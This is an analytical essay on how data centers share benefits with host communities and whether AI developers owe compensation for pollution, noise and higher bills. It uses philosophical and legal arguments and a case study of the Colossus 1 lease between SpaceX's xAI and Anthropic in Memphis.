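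FAS advises governments that waive taxes to ask for a fund at least as large as the taxes waived. That is the right sum only if the company would have built without the tax break. Nobody can observe what the company would have done, and the company has reason to say it would have gone elsewhere. One local official told FAS that incentives are necessary to attract data centers, but Lancaster and St. Louis attracted developers without local tax breaks, which suggests that incentives aren't always necessary. St. Louis projects $432 million in revenue over ten years.

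In Frederick County, the developer promised more than $110 million for schools, parks, fire engines, farmland preservation and other projects. The county can move the money between these projects without asking the developer. In return, the county froze the zoning rules for the site during construction. The developer also agreed to support a future state tax on data center equipment, which could eventually bring in more than the promised money and would apply to its competitors too.

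Gifts can create problems that taxes don't. The Warrenton agreement includes $45 million over 15 years for the county sheriff's department, whose officers might have to police a protest at the site. In Festus, the payments, including $5 million for a fire station, depend on the developer getting its tax break. A projected contribution in Pima County, Arizona, is at the developer's sole discretion, which makes it charity that residents can't claim as their share. With ordinary tax revenue, elected officials can decide each year what the place needs most.

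#### Jobs

Data centers employ many people during construction but few once they are running. CoreWeave expects about 600 construction jobs in Lancaster, 70 permanent jobs at launch and about 175 over time. The FAS memo puts the average permanent workforce of a data center at 157 and the average subsidy at $1.4 million to $2.1 million per permanent job. In El Paso, local tax incentives for the first phase are worth about $110 million. If the project created only the 50 jobs the deal requires, the incentives would come to $2.2 million per job.

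Construction wages benefit a region, but the work is temporary, and many of the workers may live elsewhere. CoreWeave estimates that each data center job supports more than six others across the country. Even if that is right, few of those jobs may be near the site.

Some contracts penalize a shortfall in jobs. El Paso can reduce its tax rebates if the company hires too few people, and the Warrenton developer has to pay more tax if it misses its target of 70 jobs. These terms, which appear in FAS's own comparison, contradict its conclusion that none of the ten contracts contains a binding job requirement.

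State tax breaks come on top of local ones. Good Jobs First, a subsidy tracker cited in the FAS memo, found that Virginia gives up nearly $1 billion a year in state and local revenue. Of the 36 states with data center subsidies, only 11 disclose which companies receive them, so residents of the other 25 can't compare what their state gives a company with what the company gives their town.

### Pennsylvania's order

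On August 18, 2026, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an executive order that links state permits and tax breaks to the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) standards. *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) covers data centers with a peak demand above 25 megawatts. If a developer signs a binding consent order with the state's environmental agency and promises to follow the standards, the agency will issue each state permit as soon as it is ready, provided the project has all its local approvals.

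A developer that doesn't sign can still build. But the agency won't start its review until the project has its local approvals and any water permits, and it won't issue any permit until it has reviewed every application. *What Shapiro's new data center order does* (Meyer, 2026) reports that state officials think hardly anyone will choose this route. Developers that reject the standards also lose an exemption from the state's 6 percent sales tax. On $1 billion of computers, that exemption is worth $60 million, three times what Lancaster will receive for its two funds.

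The order does much less to guarantee community benefits. It mentions CBAs only once, when it directs the state's economic development department to write guidance on them. WHYY's *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs wide-ranging executive order reining in data center development* reported that developers must negotiate a CBA once a municipality approves their project, but this duty applies only to those that accept the GRID standards. Pennsylvania DCED's *The Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards* requires them to hold "good faith discussions" on subjects including noise, traffic and payments for local priorities. Before opening, a developer can submit either a finished agreement or a report on the progress of the talks, so it could open without an agreement.

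The template for the consent order is somewhat firmer. According to the guide from Fair Shake and PennFuture, it requires the developer to offer municipal and county officials a CBA, and the state can fine violators $25,000 to $100,000 a day. But the state may negotiate different terms with each developer. The guide also estimates that a day's delay costs a data center company millions of dollars in revenue, so developers probably worry more about losing a permit than about the fines.

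John Quigley, a former head of the state's environmental agency, criticized the standards in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Data Center Regulation (Or Not) in Pennsylvania*, published before the governor signed the order. He objected that they didn't require companies to fund community priorities and that nobody could enforce "good faith." The signed order adds incentives and penalties but sets no minimum payment.

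The job requirements are also low. A developer must create 200 construction jobs and, within four years, 50 jobs that pay at least 125 percent of the state's average wage. It must also pay its employees at the site at least $1.5 million a year in total. That is only $30,000 each for 50 people, so any company that meets the wage rule easily meets this one.

Towns may gain most from the order's rules on timing. Developers used to get state permits and start moving earth before the town had decided, which put pressure on local officials to approve the project. Now the town decides first, so it can negotiate before it votes, while the developer still needs its approval. But state law requires every municipality to allow each type of land use somewhere, so a town can't threaten to exclude data centers altogether.

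This system relies on a state tax exemption that officials expect to cost more than $2 billion by mid-2031. Pennsylvania's taxpayers are therefore paying companies to accept standards that the legislature could make mandatory. Shapiro had asked legislators to attach the standards to the exemption, but they didn't pass the bill, and a governor can't impose such requirements on every data center without the legislature.

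### Payments that grow with the project

A fixed payment can become very small relative to a site that keeps expanding. A template from the NAACP, a civil rights organization, instead ties benefits to a data center's power use, water use or tax breaks. Power use is a good basis for payment because the utility already measures it. In an example from Columbia Law School, Byron, New York, a town of fewer than 3,000 people, negotiated almost $25 million over 20 years from a 280-megawatt solar farm, or about $4,500 per megawatt per year. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data center would pay about $4.5 million a year.

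The FAS memo also suggests giving hosts a share of profits or part ownership. Hosts would then gain if AI became far more valuable than expected. But a company can move profits away from the site, for instance by charging its own subsidiary a low rent. If the data center failed, a town that owned part of it would lose the value of its shares as well as the tax revenue. Part ownership also gives the town a financial reason to ignore complaints about the data center's noise.

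Lower electricity bills would benefit residents directly. A fixed credit on each bill is better than a lower price per kilowatt-hour, because a lower price encourages people to use more power when the grid may already be short of it. Tenants whose landlords pay the electricity bill would need a separate payment.

Some communities want a share of what data centers produce. In the *Community Benefits Agreement Suggestions from the committee members* (2026), a wish list from the Town of Lysander, New York, six committee members supported free or cheap waste heat for homes, schools, farms or businesses, and two wanted AI and cloud capacity for municipal projects. A school could use free computing only if its staff knew what to do with it, whereas it could spend cash on computing or on other needs, such as roof repairs.

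A state or national fund could spread the gains much further. Alaska has used oil money to pay its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Alaska owns much of the oil, but no state owns the gains from AI in that way, so a similar fund for data centers would probably have to rely on taxes. Berkeley Lab projects that US data centers will use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. If the US government charged them $1 per megawatt-hour, it would raise $325 million to $580 million that year, or roughly $1 to $1.70 per American. The same charge on a single one-gigawatt site would raise $8.8 million a year, which is $880 per person in a town of 10,000.

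A charge on electricity would therefore have to be much higher to give everyone a meaningful dividend. A tax on AI developers' profits might raise more and would be more closely tied to the gains people want to share. Still, counties couldn't waive a uniform electricity charge to outbid each other, which would be an advantage even if the charge were small.

### Neighbors, people harmed, or everyone

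People harmed by a project should be paid first, but as compensation rather than as a share of the benefits. If owners could count these payments as benefit-sharing, they could appear generous while only repairing their own damage. Once owners have repaired the harm, the people who suffered it have no stronger claim to the remaining gain than others who contributed as much.

Giving all the benefits to the nearest residents lets them see what the project brings and makes them more likely to accept it. But neighborhoods with planned data centers have higher average incomes and less poverty than those without any, so this rule would often favor places that are already better off. It would also make a town's share depend on where a power line happens to run.

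The arguments for sharing benefits with the host town also support sharing them with a wider group. Ratepayers across a region paid for the grid, and the state built the highways and trained many of the workers. The town contributes the site and its permission, which may justify a somewhat larger share, especially if few other places would be suitable. A reasonable division would let local governments collect their ordinary taxes in full and put any additional charge into a state or national fund.

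Local taxes can still leave out people who live just across a boundary. Minnesota has dealt with this problem since the 1970s by making municipalities around Minneapolis and St. Paul pool 40 percent of the growth in their commercial and industrial tax base. The state redistributes the pool in favor of places with less taxable property. A similar rule could give a town part of the tax revenue from a data center in a neighboring town. State law can't do the same for South Memphis, where residents breathe exhaust from turbines in Mississippi. Tennessee and Mississippi would have to agree to share the money, or Congress would have to tax the data center and distribute the revenue itself.

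## Whether bearing the costs creates an obligation

The case that an AI developer owes repair to the people who bear its costs has four premises:

1. The project leaves some people worse off than they would have been without it.
2. Those people did not agree to it.
3. The developer gains from it.
4. Anyone who gains by setting others back without their agreement owes them repair.

If all four are true, the developer has an obligation to repair the harm to those people. Companies that share a project need to settle which of them pays only if that obligation exists.

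### Testing the premises

The gas turbines at Southaven, Mississippi, left some people worse off because they raised pollution in an area where more than 100,000 people live. But not every neighbor of a project is worse off. A household that only finds the building ugly has not lost anything in the relevant sense, and a ratepayer whose bill falls is better off. Other households both lose and gain. Suppose noise harms a family by the equivalent of $1,000 a year, while the data center's property taxes cut the family's tax bill by $300. The family's net loss is equivalent to $700 a year. Gains and losses can't be offset this way between households, because one family's tax cut doesn't compensate another family for lost sleep.

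Most residents never agreed to the project, and a council's vote doesn't count as their consent. People who move in later are a harder case. If noise has already cut $20,000 from the price of a house, the buyer has received a discount for putting up with it and the seller has taken the loss. The claim to compensation therefore belongs to the seller, and the buyer has one only if the site becomes louder after the sale.

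Whether the developer gains matters less than it seems. A trucker who knocks down a garden wall has to pay for it even if the delivery loses money. Similarly, a developer that loses money on a data center, for example because fewer customers want AI than it expected, is not excused from paying for the harm it causes. Gain becomes important only when the party that might have to pay did not cause the harm.

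The premise that people owe repair whenever they gain by setting others back without their agreement is too broad. A new bakery that takes half of an old bakery's customers owes it nothing, because the old bakery had no claim to those customers. Households, similarly, usually have no claim to last year's electricity price. A narrower premise is more plausible, namely that people owe repair when they set others back, without their agreement, in something those others have a claim to. People have strong claims to their health and to the ordinary use of their homes, and much weaker ones to the view across someone else's field.

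Even the narrower premise needs a justification. Philosophers and courts have offered four, which protect different people and suit different costs.

### Those who cause harm should pay

The simplest justification is that people should pay for the harm they cause. Fornaroli's *Making Up for What?* reviews a 2023 book by the philosopher Adam Slavny that defends two versions of this idea. In the first, a person who breaks a duty not to harm someone must then give the victim's interests more regard than was required before. In the second, even a person who harms someone without fault has a duty to reduce the harm, usually by paying for it.

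The version about wrongdoing fits exhaust from turbines that lack a legally required permit. The NAACP has sued SpaceXAI, under the name xAI, over the Southaven turbines. Mississippi had treated them as mobile equipment and let the company run them without an air permit. On October 30, 2026, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the suit and held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under the state's air quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The judge has not yet decided whether the company broke the law.

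If the company did wrong, the permit for the permanent plant on the site gives a rough measure of the wrong. The turbines emit about five times the nitrogen oxides that this permit allows, and Qiang and colleagues estimate that they do $49 million of damage a year. If damage is proportional to emissions, turbines within the limit would do about $10 million of damage a year, and the excess emissions account for the other $39 million. The company, as a wrongdoer, would owe repair for at least that $39 million. On Slavny's account, it would also owe more care than a permit would have required at the start, such as air monitors on both sides of the state line.

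A duty to repair harm caused without fault is more controversial. Slavny defends it with an argument from self-defense. Suppose the wind blows a man off a ledge toward a stranger below. Many philosophers think that, although he has done nothing wrong, he should accept a greater burden than a bystander would have to in order to avoid crushing the stranger. Slavny concludes that if the man didn't bear that burden beforehand, he should bear it afterwards as compensation. Fornaroli replies that the falling man is as innocent as a bystander and is usually just better placed to help. If a bystander could prevent twice as much harm by accepting a slightly greater burden, perhaps the bystander should act instead. This dispute matters little for data centers, because a company that runs turbines every day does so on purpose and can find out where the exhaust goes.

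Causation alone can't settle every dispute. A data center's noise disturbs a family's sleep only because the center is running and the family lives nearby, so both are among the causes. People blame the data center because they think the family has a right to sleep at home and the company has no right to disturb them. The principle works best when these rights are already clear, as when a company pollutes without a required permit. It protects everyone the pollution harms, in any state, but it requires evidence of what caused the harm.

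### Those who justifiably infringe a right still owe its owner

Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, imagined a backpacker who is caught in a mountain blizzard and breaks into a locked cabin. The backpacker shelters there for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought the backpacker was right to do this but still owed the owner compensation. The act is a justified infringement, meaning that it goes against someone's right but is permissible because enough is at stake. For Feinberg, the duty to pay shows that the owner's right still held during the emergency. If it hadn't, the backpacker might offer sympathy or charity but would owe nothing.

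The best-known legal example is the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *R. C. Vincent and Another v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910). In November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced each rope that broke, while the waves threw the ship against the dock. A jury put the damage at $500. The court accepted that the crew had shown good judgment, but it made the shipowner pay because the crew had deliberately held the ship in place, saving it but damaging the dock. It added that the owner would have owed nothing if the storm had thrown a disabled ship against the dock. Two judges dissented because they considered the damage an unavoidable accident.

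The case puzzles lawyers because, as the legal scholar Jaffey explains, a claim over unauthorized use of property normally requires a wrong, and the court seemed to find none. Keating (2005), in *Property Right and Tortious Wrong in Vincent v. Lake Erie*, answers that it was reasonable to keep the ship at the dock but would have been wrong to do so without paying for the damage. Slavny likewise argues that some harmful acts are permissible only if the person who does them compensates the victims.

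This justification fits lawful smoke and noise, such as the pollution that would remain at Southaven even with controls on every turbine. Unlike the backpacker at the cabin, a company building a data center isn't facing an emergency. According to Chapman, in *NOMOS XXXIII*, the philosopher Loren Lomasky thinks people may infringe rights to avoid death or a moral catastrophe. A company that wants to open before the grid can serve it faces neither, and it has months to negotiate with neighbors or order cleaner equipment. This weakens the company's excuse without weakening the neighbors' claim. If a freezing backpacker has to pay for a window, a company that could have waited has at least as much reason to pay for its damage.

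The philosopher Shafer-Landau describes a rival theory of rights that poses a more serious challenge. On this theory, the cabin owner's right already contains an exception for emergencies, so the backpacker does not infringe it. A company could likewise argue that its neighbors' right to clean air does not cover pollution that its permit allows. Feinberg objected that nobody has ever written out a right with all its exceptions, so people would not know which rights they have. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson objected that such rights would explain nothing, presumably because someone has to decide who should win before writing the exception.

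The rival theory seems right about everyday pollution, where the burdens are small and roughly mutual. Drivers breathe each other's exhaust, and hardly anyone thinks that each trip creates an obligation. But the family beside the turbines does nothing comparable to the company. A permit is weak evidence that the family has no claim, especially if a regulator in another state issued it.

In *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, Christie (2006) argues that philosophers have read too much into the case. The storm threatened only property, and the dissenting judges thought everyone agreed that the shipowner would have owed nothing if the first ropes had held. Christie also cites a British case from 1877, in which a storm drove an abandoned ship into a dock and the House of Lords refused to make its owner pay without proof of fault.

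In Christie's view, someone who destroys property to save a life owes nothing, but nobody may destroy another person's property to save their own property. This is little help to data center owners, who aren't saving a life and would have no right to damage a neighbor's property even if they paid for it. The British case concerned an accident. It is closer to a fuel tank bursting in a tornado than to turbine exhaust, which is the expected result of running the turbine.

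Some harms are too serious for a company to justify by paying afterwards. Slavny distinguishes negating a harm, which makes the victim's future well-being just what it would have been without the harm, from counterbalancing it, which gives the victim an equal amount of well-being in a different form. Replacing the cabin's broken window comes close to negating the damage. Money for months of bad sleep can at best counterbalance the loss, and no payment does either for someone who dies. Harms that can be negated are easier to justify, so a company has a better case for building first and paying later if it causes modest noise than if its exhaust endangers lives.

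### Those who benefit should pay, even without fault

People may also owe repair because they gained from someone else's wrong. *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable* (Butt) defends this "beneficiary pays" principle with a story. A woman leaves £1,000 and a note asking a gardener to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock. An enemy swaps the note, so the gardener cuts her neighbor's hedge instead. The neighbor had meant to order the same peacock for the same price but forgot to post the letter. He comes home delighted and has the cash ready when the woman knocks and explains what happened.

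Butt thinks the neighbor should give her the envelope, though audiences are sharply divided on the case. The neighbor did nothing wrong when he received the money, but he would take advantage of the wrong by keeping it. Butt compares refusing to pay with telling a child that a bully was wrong to steal the child's ball and throw it over the fence, and then keeping the ball.

Electricity bills can resemble the hedge, as when a regulator makes other customers cover $167 million of the cost of serving a data center. The data center's owner may have done nothing wrong and may even have expected to pay the whole cost. But it has still benefited at the other customers' expense, so on Butt's principle it should repay them if the regulator acted unjustly. The argument is weaker if the regulator made an honest mistake. Butt suggests that people may also have reason to give up what they gain from others'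 losses when nobody wrongly caused those losses, but says that this would need a different rationale.

The principle applies less well when higher market prices raise electricity bills. The owners of power plants receive the extra money, so if anyone should return it, they should.

Without limits, the principle would require nearly everyone to pay compensation, including everyone who uses a chatbot trained at Southaven. Butt thinks beneficiaries owe compensation only when the wrongdoer can't repair the harm, for instance because it has no money. They should pay only until the victim has recovered the loss, and paying shouldn't leave them worse off than if the wrong had never happened. Chatbot users therefore owe nothing under this principle as long as the companies responsible can pay. Goodin and Barry suggest in *Benefiting from the Wrongdoing of Others* that if the beneficiaries' gains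 don't cover the loss, public funds could make up some of the difference.

Philosophers also disagree about what kind of duty this is. Butt treats it as a duty to repair a particular victim's loss. Fornaroli, in *On corrective and distributive requirements*, argues that it can be defended only as a matter of fair shares. If Fornaroli is right, a regulator could correct the bills by dividing the utility's costs fairly, without showing that the data center's owner owes each household a debt.

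### Public burdens should not fall on a few

The last justification concerns what the public owes to people who bear a burden on its behalf. It comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). A shipbuilder with a contract to build 11 boats for the navy defaulted, so the government took over 10 unfinished hulls and the materials. The builder's unpaid suppliers held liens, which are legal claims on property that secure a debt, but couldn't enforce them against the government.

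The Court ruled that the government had taken the suppliers' property and had to compensate them. It explained that the Fifth Amendment bars the government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that the public as a whole should bear.

This principle gives a data center's neighbors little legal help, because it restricts governments rather than companies and protects property rather than health. The Court also said that many losses from lawful government action don't require compensation. Three justices dissented even in *Armstrong*, partly because the government had only acted under an ordinary contract.

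The moral idea applies more widely, and it best fits cases where the landscape changes. Suppose a council rezones farmland for a data center, and ten families can no longer use their gardens because of the traffic and floodlights. The company has followed the zoning rules, and the families may have no right to a dark, quiet field next door. But the council has chosen to burden ten families so that the whole county can collect more tax. The county should share that burden, for instance by paying for a wooded bank between the houses and the site or buying the homes of families who want to leave.

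This argument requires that the project serve a public purpose and that its costs fall much more heavily on a few people than on everyone else. If the gains are mostly private, the public has less reason to pay and the company has more. Bot Mutiny reports that xAI told a federal appeals court that the US military relies on its Grok models to choose targets. If a data center serves national defense, the whole country has a reason to help pay its costs instead of leaving families in Southaven to bear them alone.

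| Justification | What it requires | Whom it protects | AI cost it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who cause harm should pay | Evidence that the company caused the harm, and usually a broken duty | Anyone harmed, however far away | Unpermitted smoke |
| Those who justifiably infringe a right still owe its owner | A right that survives the permission to infringe it | People whose health or homes bear a deliberate, one-sided burden | Lawful smoke and noise |
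| Those who benefit should pay | A gain that comes from someone else's loss | People whom the wrongdoer can't or won't repay | A higher bill that results from wrongly assigned costs |
| Public burdens should not fall on a few | A public purpose and a concentrated burden | Small groups that lose so that many others can gain | A changed landscape |

A family may have a claim on several of these grounds, but together they support only one payment. If the family lost $10,000, a payment of $10,000 covers the loss, however many grounds apply.

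### Objections to the obligation

#### The company obeyed the law

The crew of the *Reynolds* acted prudently and broke no law, yet the shipowner had to pay for the damage to the dock. A permit means that the state allows a company to operate, but it doesn't settle who should bear the losses.

Laws also miss some harms. Noise ordinances often use a decibel scale that gives little weight to low frequencies, so a hum can keep people awake without exceeding the limit. Freedman (2026) reports in *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances* that residents of Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, have sued over a hard-to-measure hum from a Microsoft data center. By September 2026, residents had brought lawsuits over six data centers, according to *Microsoft and xAI data centers face growing complaints from nearby residents* (Udinmwen, 2026).

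A company that obeys the law does not deserve punishment. It may also be entitled to some warning before a government adds new charges, because it chose its site and equipment under the old rules.

#### The company already pays taxes

A shopkeeper who pays taxes still owes money to a customer who breaks a leg on the shop's rotten stairs. Property taxes mostly fund services such as schools and roads, and a county has no duty to send the money to people across its border. The objection that a company's taxes already cover what it owes is even weaker if a government has waived those taxes.

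By contrast, if SpaceXAI paid a pollution tax of $49 million a year because its exhaust did $49 million of damage, it would have paid for the harm. The people harmed should then ask the government for the money, since charging the company again would make it pay twice.

Fornaroli wonders why Slavny left out a principle based on ability to pay. An AI company's wealth is a good reason for a government to tax it more, but it doesn't explain why the company owes money to a family it harmed rather than to any other, because the company would be just as rich if it had harmed nobody.

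#### Setting the rules is the state's job

Public rules are better than leaving each company to decide what it owes, because a company is a poor judge of its own debts and one that pays voluntarily may lose business to a rival that doesn't. Butt accepts that a state could organize repair itself, but his principle is meant for societies that mostly leave victims to bear their own losses. If Mississippi and Tennessee ran a fund that compensated everyone the exhaust harmed, the company would owe only its contribution to the fund. Without such a fund, the company still has to repair the harm it has caused.

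Governments don't always enforce their own rules. Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed* reports that the Trump administration asked the court to let it join the NAACP's suit as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) reports that the judge refused, and describes citizen lawsuits as a backstop when regulators fail to hold polluters accountable.

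xAI argued in its own motion that the law allowing citizens to bring such suits was unconstitutional, and the judge rejected that argument too. A company that says it leaves fairness to the law weakens its case when it tries to remove one of the ways people enforce the law.

#### Residents also use AI

A resident who pays for a chatbot, or uses a free one on the company's terms, doesn't give up a claim to sleep or clean air by doing so. Similarly, someone who orders from a restaurant can still claim damages if its delivery van hits them, because paying for a meal doesn't give the restaurant permission to injure them.

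The objection is stronger if everyone bears similar costs for similar benefits, as drivers roughly do. But suppose AI is worth $100 a year to each person in the country, and noise costs each neighbor of one data center $2,000 a year. Even if the neighbors would have no AI without that data center, they are each $1,900 worse off, while everyone else is $100 better off. The neighbors could probably use the same AI if the company had built elsewhere, so little of their $100 benefit depends on living beside the data center.

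An AI developer isn't entitled to expose its neighbors to exhaust in return for benefits they didn't ask for. This applies even if, as a company might argue, AI benefits residents who never use it, for example by speeding up medical research. Butt recalls that a contractor once repaired the philosopher David Hume's house without Hume's consent and then demanded payment. Hume objected that, by the same reasoning, tradesmen could repair any house in Edinburgh and bill the owner.

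#### Every large industry does the same

An AI developer that harms its neighbors owes them compensation, even if steel mills and warehouses also harm theirs without paying. Those industries owe compensation too. But it would be unfair to charge data centers for pollution that other industries are allowed to release for free. A government could avoid this by charging every large source in the same area the same amount per ton of nitrogen oxides.

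Critics may reply that no economy could function if every business had to pay for every effect on outsiders. That is a good reason to ignore small burdens that people impose on each other in roughly equal amounts, but not serious ones that fall on the same few thousand people year after year.

### What companies owe, what the law enforces and what would be generous

A payment is generous if nobody could fairly blame the company for refusing to make it, but a company can deserve blame for refusing even when no court would order it to pay. Butt cites the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy's example of a man who sits beside a swimming pool and lets a child drown rather than put down his drink. Even if the child had no right to his help and no law required it, people would rightly blame him, so rescuing the child would have been more than charity. Similarly, a company that knows its exhaust makes people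 ill can owe them payment even if none of them could win a lawsuit.

American law often leaves people harmed by pollution without compensation. Citizens who win a case under the Clean Air Act can get a court order and penalties against the polluter, but the penalties mostly go to the federal government and don't compensate the people who breathed the exhaust. Residents can seek compensation through a nuisance suit, which covers unreasonable interference with the use of a home. In December 2026, residents of Vineland, New Jersey, filed a class action against Microsoft and two other companies over a data center's noise. They allege that the center's gas generators and cooling systems run around the clock and disrupt their sleep, according to Lieff Cabraser (2026), one of the law firms representing them. People who breathe exhaust that has drifted hundreds of miles would find it much harder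 to prove who harmed them.

| Cost | What justice requires | What American law can enforce | What would be generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpermitted smoke | The company stops or controls it and repairs the harm | Court orders and penalties, but rarely payment for each person harmed | A clinic for people the smoke didn't harm |
| Lawful smoke and noise | The company repairs serious, one-sided harm | Nuisance claims, if residents can prove the cause and their loss | Money for households that lost nothing |
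| Higher bill | The data center's owner pays costs that regulators wrongly assigned to others | New rates, but usually no refunds of rates that regulators had approved | Help with bills that rose because of storms or fuel prices |
| Changed landscape | The public shares a heavy loss that falls on a few people | Conditions on zoning approval, and compensation only in rare cases | A park for the whole town |

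If a company gives air filters to families near its turbines and calls them a donation, it takes credit for giving them part of what it owes them. A new park for the whole town would be a gift, because the residents had no claim to it. But if the company promises the park in a signed agreement, it owes the town the park, and the town can sue to get it.

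## Which company or public body owes the obligation

Neighbors of a data center who have a good claim to redress may still get nothing if every company and agency involved can name another that should pay. One company may own the data center and another may run its models there, and a utility, a regulator and a city may each have helped it open. Colossus 1, a data center in southwest Memphis, involves all five.

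### The lease of Colossus 1

Elon Musk's company xAI opened the Colossus 1 data center in 2024 in a former factory near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood that freed slaves founded after emancipation. SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026 and now calls it SpaceXAI. In May 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, leased all of the site's computing capacity. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists that capacity as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 processors.

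Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed the price in a filing to sell shares to the public (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026, and either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice. SpaceX also disclosed in the filing that Anthropic had booked capacity at Colossus 2, the data center that runs on the Southaven turbines. Scientific American gives a total of about 325,000 processors, which would put roughly 105,000 at Colossus 2.

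The worst of the turbine problem at Colossus 1 was over by then. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city-owned utility, had to schedule a new substation, at xAI's expense, to deliver even the first 150 megawatts (Fortune, 2025). So xAI brought in gas turbines. It had at least 16 by June 2024, according to a letter to Musk from the senior Democrat on the House energy committee (Pallone, 2026), and aerial photographs showed 35 the following spring. The turbines ran for nearly a year without air permits or pollution controls, according to *Anthropic moves into Musk's Memphis data center* (Wittenberg, 2026). The county permitted 15 in July 2025, and xAI removed the others as grid power arrived. *Colossus 1 & 2*, by the energy data firm Cleanview, counts 12 turbines, with a capacity of about 198 megawatts, in a satellite image from May 13, 2026, and estimates that the site had 300 megawatts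 of grid power.

It is unclear how often those 12 turbines run. The head of the Memphis chamber of commerce described the turbines as a secondary backup behind batteries, according to WREG, a local television station. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that the computers alone can draw 340 megawatts. If that figure and Cleanview's estimate of the site's grid power are both right, the site can't run at full power for long on the grid alone. Epoch AI also saw a third substation that looked finished and connected, so the site may get more grid power than Cleanview estimates.

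In 2024 xAI promised to build an $80 million plant that would clean wastewater for cooling, so that the site could stop drawing on the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water. It paused construction in April 2026, a month before the lease, and Musk said Colossus 2 had to come first. Sarah Houston, who runs the local group Protect Our Aquifer, told the city council that finishing the plant would cost another $100 million, which equals about two and a half days of Anthropic's payments. xAI now says work could restart in early 2027.

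Estimates of the site's water use vary widely. Oil & Gas Watch gives a recorded peak of about 381,000 gallons a day in the summer of 2025. A year later, Houston put the figure at 1.2 million, according to The New Region's *Memphis AI data center fuels pollution fight in Black neighborhood* (2026). Epoch AI found that between those dates the site had switched from air-cooled chillers to cooling towers, which evaporate water. The switch may explain much of the difference.

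Residents have heard little from either company. Capital B reports that an xAI executive read a statement at a health department hearing in April 2025, the community's only chance to hear from the company in person, and left before the public comments. xAI told Fortune (2025) that its turbines complied with all applicable laws, and it has since said that local air meets federal standards. Anthropic's announcement of the lease repeated a general promise about electricity prices but didn't mention the turbines, the water plant or the people of Memphis.

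### Four rules for dividing responsibility

SpaceX controls the site. It decides which turbines run, how the building is cooled and when work on the water plant resumes. It can prevent most of the harm, usually more cheaply than anyone else could, which is a strong reason to hold it responsible. But companies can make it look as if someone else is in control. The Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025* (2025) names CTC Property LLC as the applicant for the water plant, and the county issued the turbine permit to the same company. If only the permit holder had to pay, SpaceX could avoid paying by leaving that company with no assets. The obligation should therefore fall on the company that makes the decisions, whatever name is on the permit.

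A tenant also has some control, because a customer about to spend $15 billion a year can ask for conditions before it signs, such as a date for finishing the water plant. But Anthropic's urgent need for computing power weakened its bargaining position. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) also quotes Musk as reserving the right to take the capacity back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity.

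One argument for holding tenants responsible is that owners build and run data centers to meet demand for computing power, and tenants contribute to that demand. A tenant can reply that its own contribution is zero. If Anthropic had refused the lease, SpaceX could have used the processors itself or found another customer, and Google has since bought capacity from SpaceX as well.

That reply would excuse every tenant in turn. If two factories each dump enough waste into a pond to kill all the fish, they owe the fisherman something, even though the fish would have died if only one had dumped. Dividing the harm according to each tenant's use avoids excusing them all. Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1 and about a fifth of Colossus 2, where it has 105,000 of the 550,000 processors that Cleanview estimates are there. A fifth of the $49 million in yearly health damage from the Southaven turbines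 is roughly $10 million, or less than six hours of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX. The figure is rough because some processors use more power than others.

Dividing the obligation by use doesn't mean that Anthropic caused the turbines to be installed. The number at Southaven rose from 27 to 57 between March 24 and May 9, 2026, so SpaceX had installed most of them by the time the companies announced the lease. Rankings of polluters can also depend on whether their compilers count a power plant's exhaust against its owner or against the company that uses the power. The campaign group Climate Power declared in *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (November 2026) that Anthropic had the larger air pollution footprint.

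**Profit.** Another rule makes each company pay in proportion to its profit from the site. Turbines let xAI open Colossus 1 within months. Cleanview estimates that AI data centers bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so running 150 megawatts a year early would add $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion in revenue. SpaceX owns the business that got this head start. Anthropic arrived later, and if it pays a normal market price for what it uses, it keeps little of the gain from the unpermitted turbines. This rule is hard to apply because outsiders rarely know a company's profit from one site, and a company that lost money would owe nothing for the harm it did.

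**Ability to pay.** A company doesn't owe a particular family money just because it is rich, but its wealth matters once several companies share a duty, because one of them may go bankrupt. American courts often deal with this by making each company that helped cause a single harm liable for all of it, and leaving the companies to divide the bill among themselves. The family is paid once, and the companies bear the risk that one of them can't pay.

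| Rule | Exhaust from unpermitted turbines, 2024–25 | Water used during the lease |
|---|---|---|
| Control | SpaceX, which now owns xAI | SpaceX, and Anthropic to the extent that it could set conditions |
| Contribution, divided by use | SpaceX | Anthropic |
| Profit | Mostly SpaceX | Both, in unknown shares |
| Ability to pay | Whichever company is richer | Whichever company is richer |

The company that runs the site should be responsible first, because its control lets it stop the harm as well as pay for it. If the owner doesn't repair the harm, a tenant's contribution should depend on its use of the site. Profit and wealth are more useful for making sure that somebody can pay than for deciding who owes the money.

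### Causing, contributing to and being linked to harm

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, offer a more developed way to separate an owner's duties from a customer's. They are not binding law. They cover serious matters such as health and access to water, so they hardly apply to a slightly higher electricity bill.

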